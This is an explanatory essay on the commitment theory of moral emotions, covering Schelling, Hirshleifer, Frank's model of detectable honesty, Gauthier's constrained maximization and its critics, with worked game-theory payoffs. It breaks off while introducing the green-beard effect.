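# Moral emotions as commitment devices when minds are fully readable or wholly unreadable

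## What problem would a moral emotion solve?

Moral emotions are feelings, such as guilt, sympathy and anger at unfairness, that move people to keep faith with others or to punish them, even against their own interests. One explanation of why humans have these feelings, the commitment theory, comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which one person's best choice depends on what others choose. It treats guilt and anger as ways of binding oneself to a course of action. Someone who would feel wretched after breaking a promise is a safer partner than someone who would feel nothing, and people have reason not to cheat someone who flies into a rage at cheats. Both emotions benefit the person who has them because other people notice them and act differently. The theory therefore depends on people being able to partly read one another, and it does not immediately apply to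 minds that anyone could read perfectly or that nobody could read at all.

### Promises nobody believes

A moral emotion would solve the commitment problem, in which a person would gain if others believed a promise or a threat but will later have good reason not to carry it out. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gives the example of a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him, but the kidnapper knows that, once free, the prisoner will have good reason to talk. Schelling suggests that the prisoner confess to something that exposes him to blackmail or, if he has nothing to confess, commit such an act in front of his captor.

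A one-shot trust game has the same structure. The players are strangers who meet only once, so neither has a reputation to protect. The truster either walks away, which leaves both players with 0, or hands some money to the trustee. The money then grows, and the trustee either shares it, which gives each player 2, or keeps it all, which gives him 3 and the truster −1.

Now suppose the trustee is purely calculating: he cares only about his own payoff and works out the best move each time. He keeps the money, because 3 is more than 2. The truster can foresee this, so she walks away and both get 0. If the trustee had been unable to cheat, both could have had 2. Promising to share does not help him, since a trustee who meant to keep the money would make the same promise.

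If the truster is unsure what the trustee will do, and puts the chance of his sharing at p, she can expect 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 from trusting him. That is better than walking away only if p is above one third. Anything that raises her estimate above one third is worth 2 to an honest trustee and 3 to a dishonest one. Much of the trouble with the theory comes from the dishonest trustee's larger gain.

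Real strangers do better than the calculation suggests. The economists Eric Schniter and Roman Sheremeta noted in 2014 that unrelated people often trust each other enough to gain from a one-shot exchange, especially when they can easily communicate their intentions and emotions.

When both players face the temptation at once, the game is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player either cooperates or defects, and neither sees the other's choice before making their own. These are one player's payoffs, and the other player's mirror them:

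| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 0 |

Against a cooperator, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, defecting earns 0 and cooperating earns −1. Defecting earns 1 more whatever the other player does, so game theorists say that it dominates cooperation. A calculating player doesn't need to guess the other's move, and two such players both defect and get 0 each. Schelling used a game of this shape, with other numbers, to show what promises are for. If the players move in turn, one must be able to bind himself to cooperate so that the other can safely go first, but if they move at the same time, both must be able to bind themselves.

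### Threats nobody fears

A calculating player also has trouble making credible threats. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum, say $10, with a responder. If the responder rejects the split, both get nothing. A calculating responder accepts $1, because $1 is more than nothing. He may have announced beforehand that he would refuse anything under $4, but once the offer is made, refusing it would cost him $1. The proposer knows this, so he offers $1 and keeps $9.

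If the proposer had believed the announcement, she would have offered $4, and the responder would have gained $3 without rejecting anything. Schelling thought threats were distinctive in that the more certain it is that the threatener would carry one out, the less likely he is to have to. Del Corral (2015), in *Why do people keep their promises?*, describes the commitment problem, for both promises and threats, as one in which the person no longer gains by keeping the commitment once it has succeeded. That fits promises better than threats, because a promise has to be kept after it has worked, which takes some sacrifice every time, whereas a threat has to be carried out only when it has failed. A hot temper that nobody notices is therefore very bad for its owner, who keeps rejecting low offers and never gets a higher one.

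People do not simply maximize their earnings in this game either. In *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, a review of the commitment theory, Reed and DeScioli (2017) report that responders frequently reject offers of less than half, even though they then get nothing. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) studied credible commitments made before an ultimatum game. Responders exploited these commitments, but less than theory predicts.

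### How a loss of freedom can pay

The idea that connects these games comes from Schelling's essay. He argued that in bargaining "weakness is often strength", because a person who visibly cannot back down leaves the other side to concede. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. If the buyer insists that he will pay only $16,000, the seller will not believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and agrees to forfeit $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total. His claim is now true, and he can prove it by showing the seller the bet.

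The bet is a commitment device, something that makes a later choice binding. Schelling's other examples include negotiators who stir up public opinion until they can no longer make concessions, and a corporation's legal "right" to be sued, which seems like a burden but helps it borrow money. These commitments work only if the other side knows about them. Schelling pointed out that if the seller cannot see the buyer's commitment, the buyer has given up flexibility needlessly.

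Such devices can also be cancelled. The seller in the story might find the third party and pay a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. With a feeling, there is no third party to buy off, and Schelling came close to saying so. Among the ways to make a costly threat believable, he listed pretending to want revenge so much that it outweighs the damage to oneself, and he remarked that this option is probably most open to "the truly revengeful". Similarly, a man who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

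Schelling was writing about tactics, and about three decades passed before anyone turned the remark into a theory of the emotions. *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, by the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1987), described emotions as guarantors. A guarantor is responsible for a debt if the debtor chooses not to pay. Anger backs a threat in the same way, and guilt or affection backs a promise, when the person who made it would gain by going back on it. Robert Frank's *Passions Within Reason* (1988) then modeled how honest people might prosper among cheats.

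Hirshleifer's later article *The Affections and the Passions* (1993) distinguishes two kinds of feeling that could solve this problem: affections, which are stable goodwill or ill will towards particular people, and passions, which are responses to what someone has just done, such as gratitude or anger. Either could lead the trustee to share in the trust game above. A trustee with an affection for the truster, who counts each unit of her payoff as worth w units of his own, values sharing at 2 + 2w and keeping at 3 − w, so he shares if w is above one third. A trustee without this affection will also share if his guilt at betraying her trust would outweigh the extra 1 he gains by keeping. But neither feeling guarantees that the other side will cooperate, and Hirshleifer uses King Lear as an example of benevolence failing to bring cooperation.

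Some experimental evidence supports the idea that anger acts as a guarantor of threats. Reed and DeScioli tested this in *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*. Participants acted as proposers in an online ultimatum game over one dollar. Before making an offer, each saw a written demand from the responder and a short film of the responder's face, either angry or neutral. When the responder demanded 70% of the money, an angry face drew higher offers than a neutral one. When the demand was for an even split, which proposers would have believed anyway, the face made no difference. The anger therefore seems to have worked by making a doubtful threat credible rather than by frightening people into being more generous in general. However, the responder was a trained actress following a script, so the study shows that people respond to an angry face but leaves open whether such faces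 reliably indicate who will reject the money.

Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) model the same link in *Credible Threats*. In their model, the strength of a person's anger depends on that person's beliefs. Because messages can change those beliefs, the model implies that a threat can create a genuine commitment. Their experiment on communication and costly punishment supports this prediction.

### What selection counts and what people want

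In the evolutionary version of the theory, natural selection replaces the strategist, because nobody decides to have a conscience the way Schelling's buyer decides to place a bet. In evolutionary game theory, an agent's type is the lasting disposition or set of preferences it brings to an interaction. Fitness is the material payoff that determines how common a type becomes.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player would gain by changing only their own. The only one in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. Evolutionary stability is a similar idea for populations. A type is evolutionarily stable if, when nearly everyone has it, any rare newcomer of another type earns less. The type is also stable if a newcomer earns the same against the majority but does worse than the majority type against other newcomers. Defectors are evolutionarily stable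 because a lone cooperator among them gets −1 while they get 0. Unconditional cooperators are not, because a lone defector among them gets 3 while they get 2.

In replicator dynamics, a type's share of the population grows when that type earns more than the population average and shrinks when it earns less. For a type with share x and fitness f, the equation is dx/dt = x(f − F), where F is the population's average fitness. Let x be the share of cooperators, and suppose everyone meets at random. A cooperator then earns an average of 2x − (1 − x) = 3x − 1, and a defector earns 3x. The cooperator earns exactly 1 less for every x, so the equation reduces to dx/dt = −x(1 − x), and the cooperators' share shrinks toward zero. If cooperators met only one another, they would earn 2 and defectors would earn 0, so the cooperators' share would grow.

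The reason a trait spread is different from the aim of the person who has it, so an evolutionary explanation of moral feelings does not make them selfish. In *How the Mind Works*, Pinker (1997) gives the example of a mother who wishes she could change places with her child, who is about to undergo surgery. The success of her genes may explain why she has this wish, but the wish is still entirely unselfish. People also need not know why they have a feeling. Reed and DeScioli point out that people felt disgust, which protects against infection, long before anyone had heard of microbes.

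A trustee who shares because he would otherwise feel guilty prefers sharing, all things considered, but his fitness from the encounter is 2 when it could have been 3. A clear conscience does not make up the difference, since Hirshleifer insisted that an emotion survives competition with calculating self-interest only if it brings a material gain and not just a good feeling. In the commitment theory, that gain comes from being trusted by people who would otherwise have walked away.

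Some writers object to calling an emotion a commitment device. In *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, Fessler and Quintelier keep the term for actions that people take on purpose to hold themselves to a course. They argue that applying it to feelings splits a person into a strategist and a creature that the strategist manages. This objection has some force against loose talk of people using their anger, but much less against the evolutionary claim, which requires only that angry people did better in the past. Fessler and Quintelier also argue that a commitment backed by consequences in the outside world, such as a penalty for withdrawing savings early, is a more reliable signal than one backed by feeling. This argument is harder to dismiss, because anyone can inspect the terms of an account but needs some other way to detect a conscience.

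### Three degrees of readability

Under full transparency, each party sees the other's type exactly. Under partial transparency, each gets an informative but imperfect signal, such as a blush or a tremor in the voice. Under full opacity, nothing either party observes before acting gives any information about the other's type. The same definitions apply to computer programs, with code in place of character. Game theorists study programs that can read one another's code under the name "program equilibrium".

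The commitment theory was developed for the middle case, where people can read each other's dispositions imperfectly. Hirshleifer found that players who repay others in kind lose out to selfish calculators unless they have a high enough chance of detecting when they face one. Frank also assumed that people can tell honest partners from cheats, but not infallibly. Under those conditions, an agent can mimic a trustworthy type by showing the signs without having the disposition, and much of the theory explains how trustworthy types can survive despite mimics. Mimicry is impossible at both extremes, because nobody can pass for another type when types are fully visible, and there are no signs to copy when they are fully hidden. The argument for the middle case therefore cannot simply be extended to the extremes.

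With full opacity, every trustee looks alike to the truster, so her estimate p is the share of trustees who are honest. If more than a third are honest, she trusts everyone, and the dishonest earn 3 while the honest earn 2. If fewer than a third are honest, she trusts no one and they all earn 0. Having a conscience never raises a trustee's earnings, but it stops lowering them once the truster trusts no one, so even this simple game does not imply that honesty must vanish. It also has no implications for anger.

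Full transparency rewards people who cannot break a promise, since the honest earn 2 while everyone else earns 0, but it rewards people who cannot moderate a demand just as well. Schelling's essay gives some reason to doubt that such a world would be ideal for the honest. He imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding and everyone knows it. Whoever first names a price under that oath gets it, because the other party can only take it or leave it. If they have to bargain by letter, both may swear to incompatible prices before the post arrives, and then there is no sale. Similarly, in the ultimatum game, a responder whom the proposer could read as certain to refuse anything under $9 would get $9.

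## How does Frank's theory make honesty pay?

The economist Robert Frank argued that an honest disposition benefits its owner when other people can recognize it often and easily enough to prefer that person as a partner. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) presents a model of this idea, and his book *Passions Within Reason* develops it at length. A utility function describes what a person wants. Economists usually take it as given, but Frank let it evolve and asked which wants would help people commit to actions that will look unattractive when the time comes. One of his examples is blushing, which can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but a reputation as a blusher is an advantage where trust matters.

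### Honesty when nobody is looking

A selfish person already has some reason to be honest, because cheats who get caught lose future business. That reason disappears in what Frank calls a golden opportunity, a chance to cheat with no risk of discovery. Someone who is honest only out of self-interest will cheat when he gets such a chance, so people who know this about him will avoid giving him one.

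Frank illustrates this with the example of someone who comes home from a crowded concert and finds they have lost an envelope with $1,000 in cash inside and their name on it. Most people can think of somebody outside their family who would return the money. They have almost certainly never seen that person find a stranger's cash, and the finder could keep it without anyone knowing. Their confidence must therefore rest on a judgment of the person's character.

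Returning the envelope leaves the finder $1,000 poorer than if he had kept it. If honesty pays, it is because people who correctly judge him to be honest hire him, lend to him or go into business with him in situations where they could never check what he did.

A clever egoist who decides to be honest, hoping for the same benefit, will still gain by defecting when the moment arrives if he remains free to choose. This is the standard objection to "constrained maximization", the philosopher David Gauthier's proposal that rational people would adopt a disposition to cooperate with others who share it. *Emotions as strategic signals*, a critique of Frank's theory, argues that Frank is in effect committed to this proposal, which it regards as already refuted. The objection is a serious problem for an account of rational choice, but it is less damaging to an evolutionary account, in which nobody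 adopts the disposition and guilt changes what the person wants at the moment of temptation.

Frank also gave the emotions a second function, which is to offset impatience. He relied on psychological research in which the appeal of a reward falls roughly in inverse proportion to its delay. Suppose a shopkeeper can overcharge a customer by $10 today but will lose $30 of trade in four weeks, and that a sum due in t weeks feels worth its amount divided by 1 + t. The future loss then feels like 30/5 = $6, so he cheats. A year in advance, the $10 feels like about 19 cents and the $30 like about 53 cents, so he intends to be honest. A pang of guilt as unpleasant as losing $5 would be enough to keep him honest, because he feels it at the moment of temptation and it cuts the gain from cheating to $5, less than the $6 loss.

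Reputation is informative in Frank's theory because selfish people are usually too impatient to behave well every time they might be found out. They give in to temptations that a more patient person would resist, and some of them get caught. A long clean record is therefore evidence that a person has feelings that make cheating unpleasant, and those feelings also operate when nobody is watching. If selfish people were perfectly far-sighted, they would behave well whenever anyone might find out, and a clean record would reveal nothing about what they do in private.

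According to Collins (2012), in the book review *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, Frank's answer to why evolution did not simply make people more patient is that it modifies what already exists and need not reach the best design. Collins offers a possible history, while admitting that it may be false. Strong impatience may have served people well before complex societies offered many repeated dealings, and may still have been useful in other parts of life afterwards, so selection offset it instead of removing it. Collins also thinks that Frank gives too little weight to ordinary calculation, since people in experiments adjust their honesty to the chance of getting caught. That is a fair objection to how much honesty the theory explains, but the theory requires only that some honesty remain when that chance is zero.

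### Signs that are hard to fake

In Frank's theory, honest people benefit from their honesty only if others can recognize them. Frank pointed to signs in posture, breathing, perspiration, tone of voice and the facial muscles, which people only partly control. In his account, the feeling that stops a person from cheating also produces these signs, so someone without the feeling has to produce them some other way.

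He compared this with animal signals. Larger male toads have deeper croaks, and rivals that meet in the dark use the pitch to judge whether to fight. A small toad would gain by croaking deeply, but its body is too small to make the sound. A signal doesn't have to be impossible to fake, though. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) notes, drawing on work on biological signaling, that when a signal is somewhat hard to fake, the sender can sacrifice less and the signal can still be trustworthy.

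The first person to blush when lying would have gained nothing by it, because nobody yet knew what a blush meant. To explain how such signs began, Frank adopted the ethologist Niko Tinbergen's principle that signals usually start as by-products of something else. On this view, flushing and trembling came from bodily arousal, and observers later learned what they revealed.

Collins finds this part of the argument the least convincing, because many psychopaths appear trustworthy and faking an emotion seems easy. Such mimics might also eventually make the signs of emotion unreliable, which is a separate difficulty for the theory. Frank's model works only if those signs are informative, and its results depend heavily on how much effort it takes to read them.

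### From look-alikes to a stable mixture

In the book, Frank works through the model with a joint venture between two people, which has the form of a prisoner's dilemma. One partner's payoffs are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 6 | 2 |

Some people always cooperate in such ventures and the rest always defect. Let h be the share of cooperators. If the two types look exactly alike, people pair at random. Cooperators then earn 4h on average, always 2 less than defectors, so they die out as they did in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, and everyone ends up with 2. *The Evolution of Trust(worthiness) in the Net* (Güth and Kliemt, 2004) similarly suggests that trustworthiness must be detectable to survive in large groups. Full opacity is harsher here than in the trust game described earlier, because Frank's cooperators keep entering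 ventures with cheats, while the honest in the trust game stop losing ground once nobody trusts anyone.

Now suppose that everyone can tell cooperators from defectors. In *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, a short summary of the argument, Frank imagines that every defector is born with a letter D on the forehead. Cooperators deal only with one another and earn 4, while defectors are left to deal with one another and earn 2, so the defectors die out. Since real societies contain both honest people and cheats, Frank concludes that telling them apart must cost something.

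So let a cooperator pay 1 to inspect potential partners and be sure of finding another cooperator. Inspecting leaves her with 4 − 1 = 3. If she doesn't bother, she gets 4h. The payoffs at three values of h show what happens:

| Share of cooperators | Cooperator who does not inspect | Cooperator who inspects | Defector if nobody inspects | Defector if all cooperators inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
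| 50% | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 75% | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 3 | 5.6 | 2 |

When 90% of people cooperate, inspecting others isn't worth the cost. Cooperators stop inspecting, defectors exploit them, and the defectors' share of the population grows. Inspection is worth the cost when only half cooperate, because cooperators can then find one another and earn 3, while defectors earn 2. The cooperators' share therefore grows. The population settles at 75% cooperators, where inspecting and not inspecting yield the same payoff, and selection returns it to that level if it drifts in either direction.

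More generally, if inspection costs c, the population settles where 4h = 4 − c, or h = 1 − c/4. A cost of 0.4 leaves 10% defectors, and a cost of 1 leaves 25%. Once the cost reaches 2, honesty has no advantage, because a cooperator who inspects earns no more than a defector. As long as inspection has any cost, honesty never becomes universal in the model, because nobody in a wholly honest population would have a reason to inspect.

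The weakest assumption in this version is that a payment of 1 secures an honest partner however rare honest people are. Collins summarizes Frank as holding that when almost everyone cheats, the few honest people will work hard to find one another and will profit from it. But the search can cost as much as they gain. If one person in twenty is honest and a cooperator examines candidates one at a time, she will examine twenty on average. Even at 0.1 per candidate, the search costs 2, which leaves her with 2, the same as the cheats.

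The 1987 paper replaces the perfect inspection with a sign that varies by degree. Honest people tend to show more of it than dishonest people, but the two ranges overlap, so an observer must also consider how common honesty is in the population. Suppose she sees a level of the sign that is twice as common among honest people as among cheats. If half the population is honest, the chance that this person is honest is two thirds, and with the payoffs above a cooperator can expect 4 × 2/3, or about 2.7, from the venture. If she could get 2 elsewhere, she should go ahead. If only a fifth of the population is honest, the same sign implies a chance of one third and an expected payoff of about 1.3, so she should decline. If 5% is honest, she would need a sign more than nineteen times as common among honest people as among cheats. An honest person therefore gains much less from showing the same sign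 in a population where few people are honest.

### How accurate do people have to be?

In Frank's account, honest people gain by choosing one another as partners. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (Akdeniz and Van Veelen, 2021) points out that cooperation can also evolve when people cannot choose their partners, as long as they can tell often enough whom they are facing. It describes conditional cooperators, who cooperate with their own kind and defect against defectors.

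A simple example, which is not from Frank or from Akdeniz and Van Veelen, shows roughly how often people must read each other correctly for honesty to be worthwhile. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets −1. People meet at random and have to play. A conditional cooperator judges the other player and defects if she suspects a defector. She spots a defector with probability d and wrongly suspects a fellow cooperator with probability f.

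When two conditional cooperators meet, each cooperates with probability 1 − f. Each act of cooperation costs the person who makes it 1 and gives the other player 3. On average, then, a conditional cooperator receives 3(1 − f), pays 1 − f, and keeps 2(1 − f). A rare defector among them gets 3 whenever he escapes notice and 0 otherwise, which comes to 3(1 − d). Honesty pays if

2(1 − f) > 3(1 − d).

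If people are equally accurate about both types, so that d and 1 − f both equal a, the condition becomes 2a > 3(1 − a), and a must be above 60%. Guessing at random gives 50%, so fairly modest skill would be enough. The required accuracy depends on the cost and benefit of cooperating. If cooperating still cost 1 but gave the other player 10, accuracy above about 53% would be enough. If it cost 2 and gave 3, people would have to be right more than 75% of the time.

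The two kinds of mistake also matter differently. If people wrongly suspect one honest person in ten, they need to catch just over 40% of defectors for honesty to be profitable. If they wrongly suspect four in ten, they need to catch more than 60%. A suspicious population can therefore catch many cheats and still make honesty unprofitable, because honest people lose ventures with one another.

These figures apply when nearly everyone is already honest. Conditional cooperators earn more than defectors only if their share of the population, x, is above (1 − d)/[2(d − f)], which is one sixth at 80% accuracy and three eighths at 70%. Below that share they meet too many defectors whom they fail to spot, and they die out. Above it they take over. This game therefore has no stable mixture, and the population ends up either honest or dishonest, depending on where it started. So imperfect detection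 alone does not explain why honest people and cheats coexist. They coexist in Frank's model because scrutiny takes effort and people give it up when cheats are scarce, whereas in this game it takes no effort, so nobody gives it up.

### Why the same theory covers anger

Economists took up Frank's model quickly. Harrington (1989) published a comment under the same title, and Frank (1989) published a reply. But Akdeniz and Van Veelen write that the idea has played a surprisingly modest role in research on the evolution of cooperation, which they blame on that field's attachment to the prisoner's dilemma. Most of the field's models explain why people would help someone else at their own expense, but a person who turns down a low offer in the ultimatum game gives up money and leaves the other player worse off too.

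Akdeniz and Van Veelen propose starting from sequential games, in which one player moves first and the other responds. A selfish player can solve such a game by backward induction, working out the last move first and then choosing the earlier moves in light of it. Game theorists call the result a subgame perfect equilibrium. People often do not play it, and Akdeniz and Van Veelen think this reveals more about morality than people's failure to defect in a prisoner's dilemma.

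The trust and ultimatum games work like the earlier ones. In the trust game, the truster has 3 euros, which become 6 if she hands them to the trustee. If she knows that the trustee is committed to returning 4, she hands them over and finishes with 4 euros and the trustee with 2, instead of 3 and 0. In the ultimatum game, a proposer divides 4 euros between himself and a responder. If he knows that the responder is committed to rejecting anything below 2, the responder gets 2 instead of at most 1.

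In both games, a feeling that changes the last move, such as guilt at keeping the money or anger at a low offer, also changes what the first mover expects and therefore does. The trustee's conscience benefits both players, who share the 3 extra euros it creates, while the responder's temper only moves a euro or two from the proposer to her.

One experiment that Akdeniz and Van Veelen discuss combines the two games. Player 1 can keep 60 kronor or invest them. If Player 1 invests, the money grows to 100 kronor and Player 2 proposes a split, which Player 1 can reject. When Player 1 could threaten to reject low offers, offers rose and more people invested. When Player 2 could make promises instead, even more people invested, and the promises were generally good. Frank had suggested that a promise can activate a commitment. Heller and Sturrock (2017), in *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs*,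 use a related idea in a model of a joint project. Partners exchange unenforceable promises about how hard they will work and can suffer psychologically if they break them. This can make the partnership more productive.

Akdeniz and Van Veelen test several other explanations of fair-minded behavior against experimental results. One popular account in economics is inequity aversion, a fixed dislike of ending up with less, or more, than the other person. They object that people reject fewer low offers when a computer generated them, and fewer when the proposer's only alternative was an even worse split. Some people reject offers even when doing so cancels only their own share, which makes the outcome more unequal. Trustees also return more when the truster chose to send the money than when the experimenter gave them the same sum to divide. These results make sense if the feelings are responses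 to what someone did and exist to influence what people do, whereas a fixed taste for equality does not predict them.

Kinship does not explain the pattern well either. Models of selection among relatives predict altruism toward close relatives, and perhaps spite toward people who are unusually unrelated. They do not predict that a person will be both generous and spiteful toward the same stranger, depending on how that stranger has just behaved.

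Habit is a harder rival explanation to dismiss. People may behave in one-off games as they would with neighbors whom they expect to see again. Akdeniz and Van Veelen reply that people in experiments distinguish quite accurately between games that are likely to continue and games that are not, so it would be odd if they failed to notice when a game happens only once. This reply weakens the habit explanation but doesn't rule it out. Akdeniz and Van Veelen also set aside the question of how credible commitment is possible, and infer from people's behavior that evolution must have found a way. They therefore argue mainly that commitment fits the evidence better than the alternatives do.

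Direct evidence that commitment benefits the committed person is scarcer, partly because most laboratory games are anonymous and so show only what people lose by having a temper. When one experiment showed proposers a responder's past decisions, responders held out for more. Some were presumably building a tough reputation on purpose, but others refused low offers even when nobody would ever learn of it. Akdeniz and Van Veelen remark that exaggerating one's commitment is only worthwhile if some people really are committed.

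Akdeniz and Van Veelen extend the argument to affection with what they call the insurance or friendship game. Each of two players is either lucky and gets 3, or unlucky and gets 0. If only one is lucky, he can help the other, which leaves both with 2. Once the luck is known, helping leaves him worse off by 1. But if good and bad luck are equally likely, two people who always help average 1.75 each, while two who never help average 1.5. People therefore benefit from finding a friend who truly cares, and from being one if others can tell. Akdeniz and Van Veelen suggest that this explains why people care so much about sincerity, and why they say "you would have done the same for me" to a friend who will never have the chance. An essay in Prospect gives a similar example from marriage. It argues that a female bird whose mate is wounded may do best to look for another male, whereas human emotions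 stop people from deserting a wounded partner, which benefits them in the long run because it holds marriages together through bad times.

The commitment theory predicts hostility just as readily. In one ultimatum experiment, players divided chips that were worth three times as much to one player as to the other. A norm that served the group would send more chips to whoever valued them more, but players sent more to whoever valued them less. Akdeniz and Van Veelen place such bargaining on the same spectrum as extortion by a mafia boss who destroys a business that pays too little protection money. Extortion shrinks the total and often moves money from the poor to the rich, so it is hard to explain as a norm that benefits the group. It makes sense as a commitment, because victims pay more to someone who will certainly retaliate.

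They explain punishment in the same way. Researchers often call it "altruistic" when someone accepts a loss to punish a cheat they will never meet again, reasoning that only the cheat's later partners benefit. But if people can see in advance who is likely to punish, they will avoid cheating that person, so the punisher benefits too. One study of onlookers found that their response depended on whether the victim belonged to their own group. This looks more like a commitment to stand up for one's own side than an effort to improve everyone's behavior.

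When people can choose their partners, honesty is an advantage and a hot temper is a disadvantage. A truster choosing between two trustees will pick the one with a conscience, while a proposer choosing between two responders will pick the one who accepts less. A temper is therefore most useful against people who cannot take their business elsewhere, such as a shopkeeper whose street the mafia controls.

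## Why do convincing fakers not take over?

A dishonest trustee who passes for honest earns 3 in the trust game, while an honest one earns 2. Mimics should therefore spread until nobody believes the signs of honesty, at which point honesty brings no benefit either. Most objections to Frank's theory involve this worry, though the oldest began as a philosophical dispute about whether a rational person could have an honest disposition at all.

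### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier compared two kinds of people. A straightforward maximizer always chooses what is best for her at the time. A constrained maximizer cooperates with anyone she expects to cooperate in return, even when she could gain by cheating, and treats everybody else as a straightforward maximizer would. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition, because it brings the most utility anyone can practically get from dealings with similar people. Second, once a person has the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

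If everyone can see everyone else's disposition, the first step looks easy. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used so far, two constrained maximizers get 2 each, while a straightforward maximizer gets 0 because nobody cooperates with her. Gauthier rejected the opposing argument that a straightforward maximizer cannot do worse than someone who passes up gains, because she makes the best of every situation she meets. He replied that other people's behavior is not fixed, since they would see her disposition and respond to it. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel thinks the argument has other flaws that Gauthier missed.

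Gauthier called real people translucent, or partly transparent. Constrained people then do better than cheats on the same condition that the conditional cooperators described earlier had to meet. If half the population is constrained, two constrained people must recognize each other more than twice as often as a cheat fools one of them. If only a tenth is constrained, they must do so more than six times as often. In Gauthier's account people choose to be constrained, whereas in the evolutionary account natural selection shapes the disposition.

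The disposition is also harder to define than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry imagines one player whose rule is "do the same as the other" and another whose rule is "do the opposite". No pair of moves satisfies both rules. If both players imitate each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the rules, which don't determine which will happen. The philosopher Peter Danielson partly solved these problems by treating players as computer programs that can read one another. He wrote an approximation of constrained maximization that cooperates with a copy of itself, but it cannot make a coherent move against every possible opponent.

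The second step has drawn more criticism. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) imagines two transparent people on a desert island. One regularly threatens to set off a bomb, hoping to enslave the other. The other becomes someone who ignores threats, because that is the only way he can stay free. Then the first man, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If it is always rational to act on a rational disposition, the other man should refuse and die. Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later revised his view. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* argues more generally that other people can reward a disposition without making the acts that follow from it any more reasonable.

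The economist Ken Binmore rejects both parts of the argument for constraint, which requires people to bind themselves to a later choice and to let others see that they have done so. *Structures of interaction and theories of practical rationality* describes Binmore and most economists as holding that a calculating player in a prisoner's dilemma cannot bind themselves, since defection dominates, but it disagrees with this reasoning. In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) says game theorists call the idea that people can reliably signal their strategic dispositions the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy", and he finds it in both Gauthier and Frank. He remarks that one only has to open a newspaper to read about successful deceit.

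In *Emotions as strategic signals*, Don Ross and Paul Dumouchel tie Frank to constrained maximization and accept Binmore's verdict that no consistent mathematics can describe games that allow it. Danielson's programs suggest a milder verdict, that the mathematics can work but describes a larger game in which someone picks a program and the programs then play the prisoner's dilemma.

### When selection chooses the disposition

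Frank's theory does not require people to choose their dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that conditional strategies are more convincing as designs for agents than as moves an agent chooses, because a design determines what kind of player the agent is. Natural selection has no foresight, but like a designer, it can give people feelings they would never have chosen and cannot switch off.

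Suppose that cheating a cooperator brings guilt as unpleasant as losing 1.5, and that cheating a cheat brings none. In terms of what the person cares about, the prisoner's dilemma becomes this:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 0 |

Two people with this conscience are playing an assurance game. Each prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria. Cooperating is rational when each expects the other to cooperate, but their fitness still depends on the payoffs in the original table.

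Ross and Dumouchel's proposal is close to this. They think emotions can serve as commitment devices in assurance games, though not in prisoner's dilemmas, so much of the disagreement is about which of the two payoff tables describes the game. But they also want to treat emotions as social signals rather than inner states. In their view, people interpret these signals by conventions that evolved culturally, and the signals' function is to help people coordinate on which game to play.

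That change is bigger than the objection requires, and it doesn't make the problem of mimics any easier. Someone who gives the conventional signals of sympathy but feels no guilt still faces the payoffs in the original table, so he still gains by defecting.

Parfit's story is much weaker in the evolutionary setting, where nobody has to claim that being killed over a coconut was rational. A disposition to ignore threats may occasionally get someone killed this way and still spread, provided that people who have it do better on average.

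Selection might not produce a constrained maximizer, though. Danielson also wrote a program for a less scrupulous rule, reciprocal cooperation, which cooperates only when the other player would cooperate in return but would defect if it didn't cooperate. Against an unconditional cooperator, it defects and gets 3, while the constrained maximizer gets 2. Against most other opponents, the two do equally well. If a population includes some unconditional cooperators and dispositions are visible, selection would therefore favor people who cooperate only with those able to retaliate. A conscience that also protects unconditional cooperators needs a further explanation, such as onlookers who refuse to deal with anyone who exploits them.

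So the appeal to selection answers the part of Binmore's criticism about commitment, but not the part about visibility. Binmore points out that Charles Darwin considered at length whether facial expressions could reliably reveal people's strategic dispositions, and rejected the idea for much the same reasons as modern game theorists. Biologists have since worked out the difficulty in detail.

### Green beards

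In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its carriers a conspicuous mark and makes them recognize and help anyone else who has it. Richard Dawkins later pictured the mark as a green beard, so this is called the green-beard effect. If a share p of the population carries the gene, and helping lowers the helper's fitness by c and raises the recipient's by b, a carrier on average gains pb and loses pc. The net gain is p(b − c), so the gene spreads whenever b is greater than c, however rare it is at the start.

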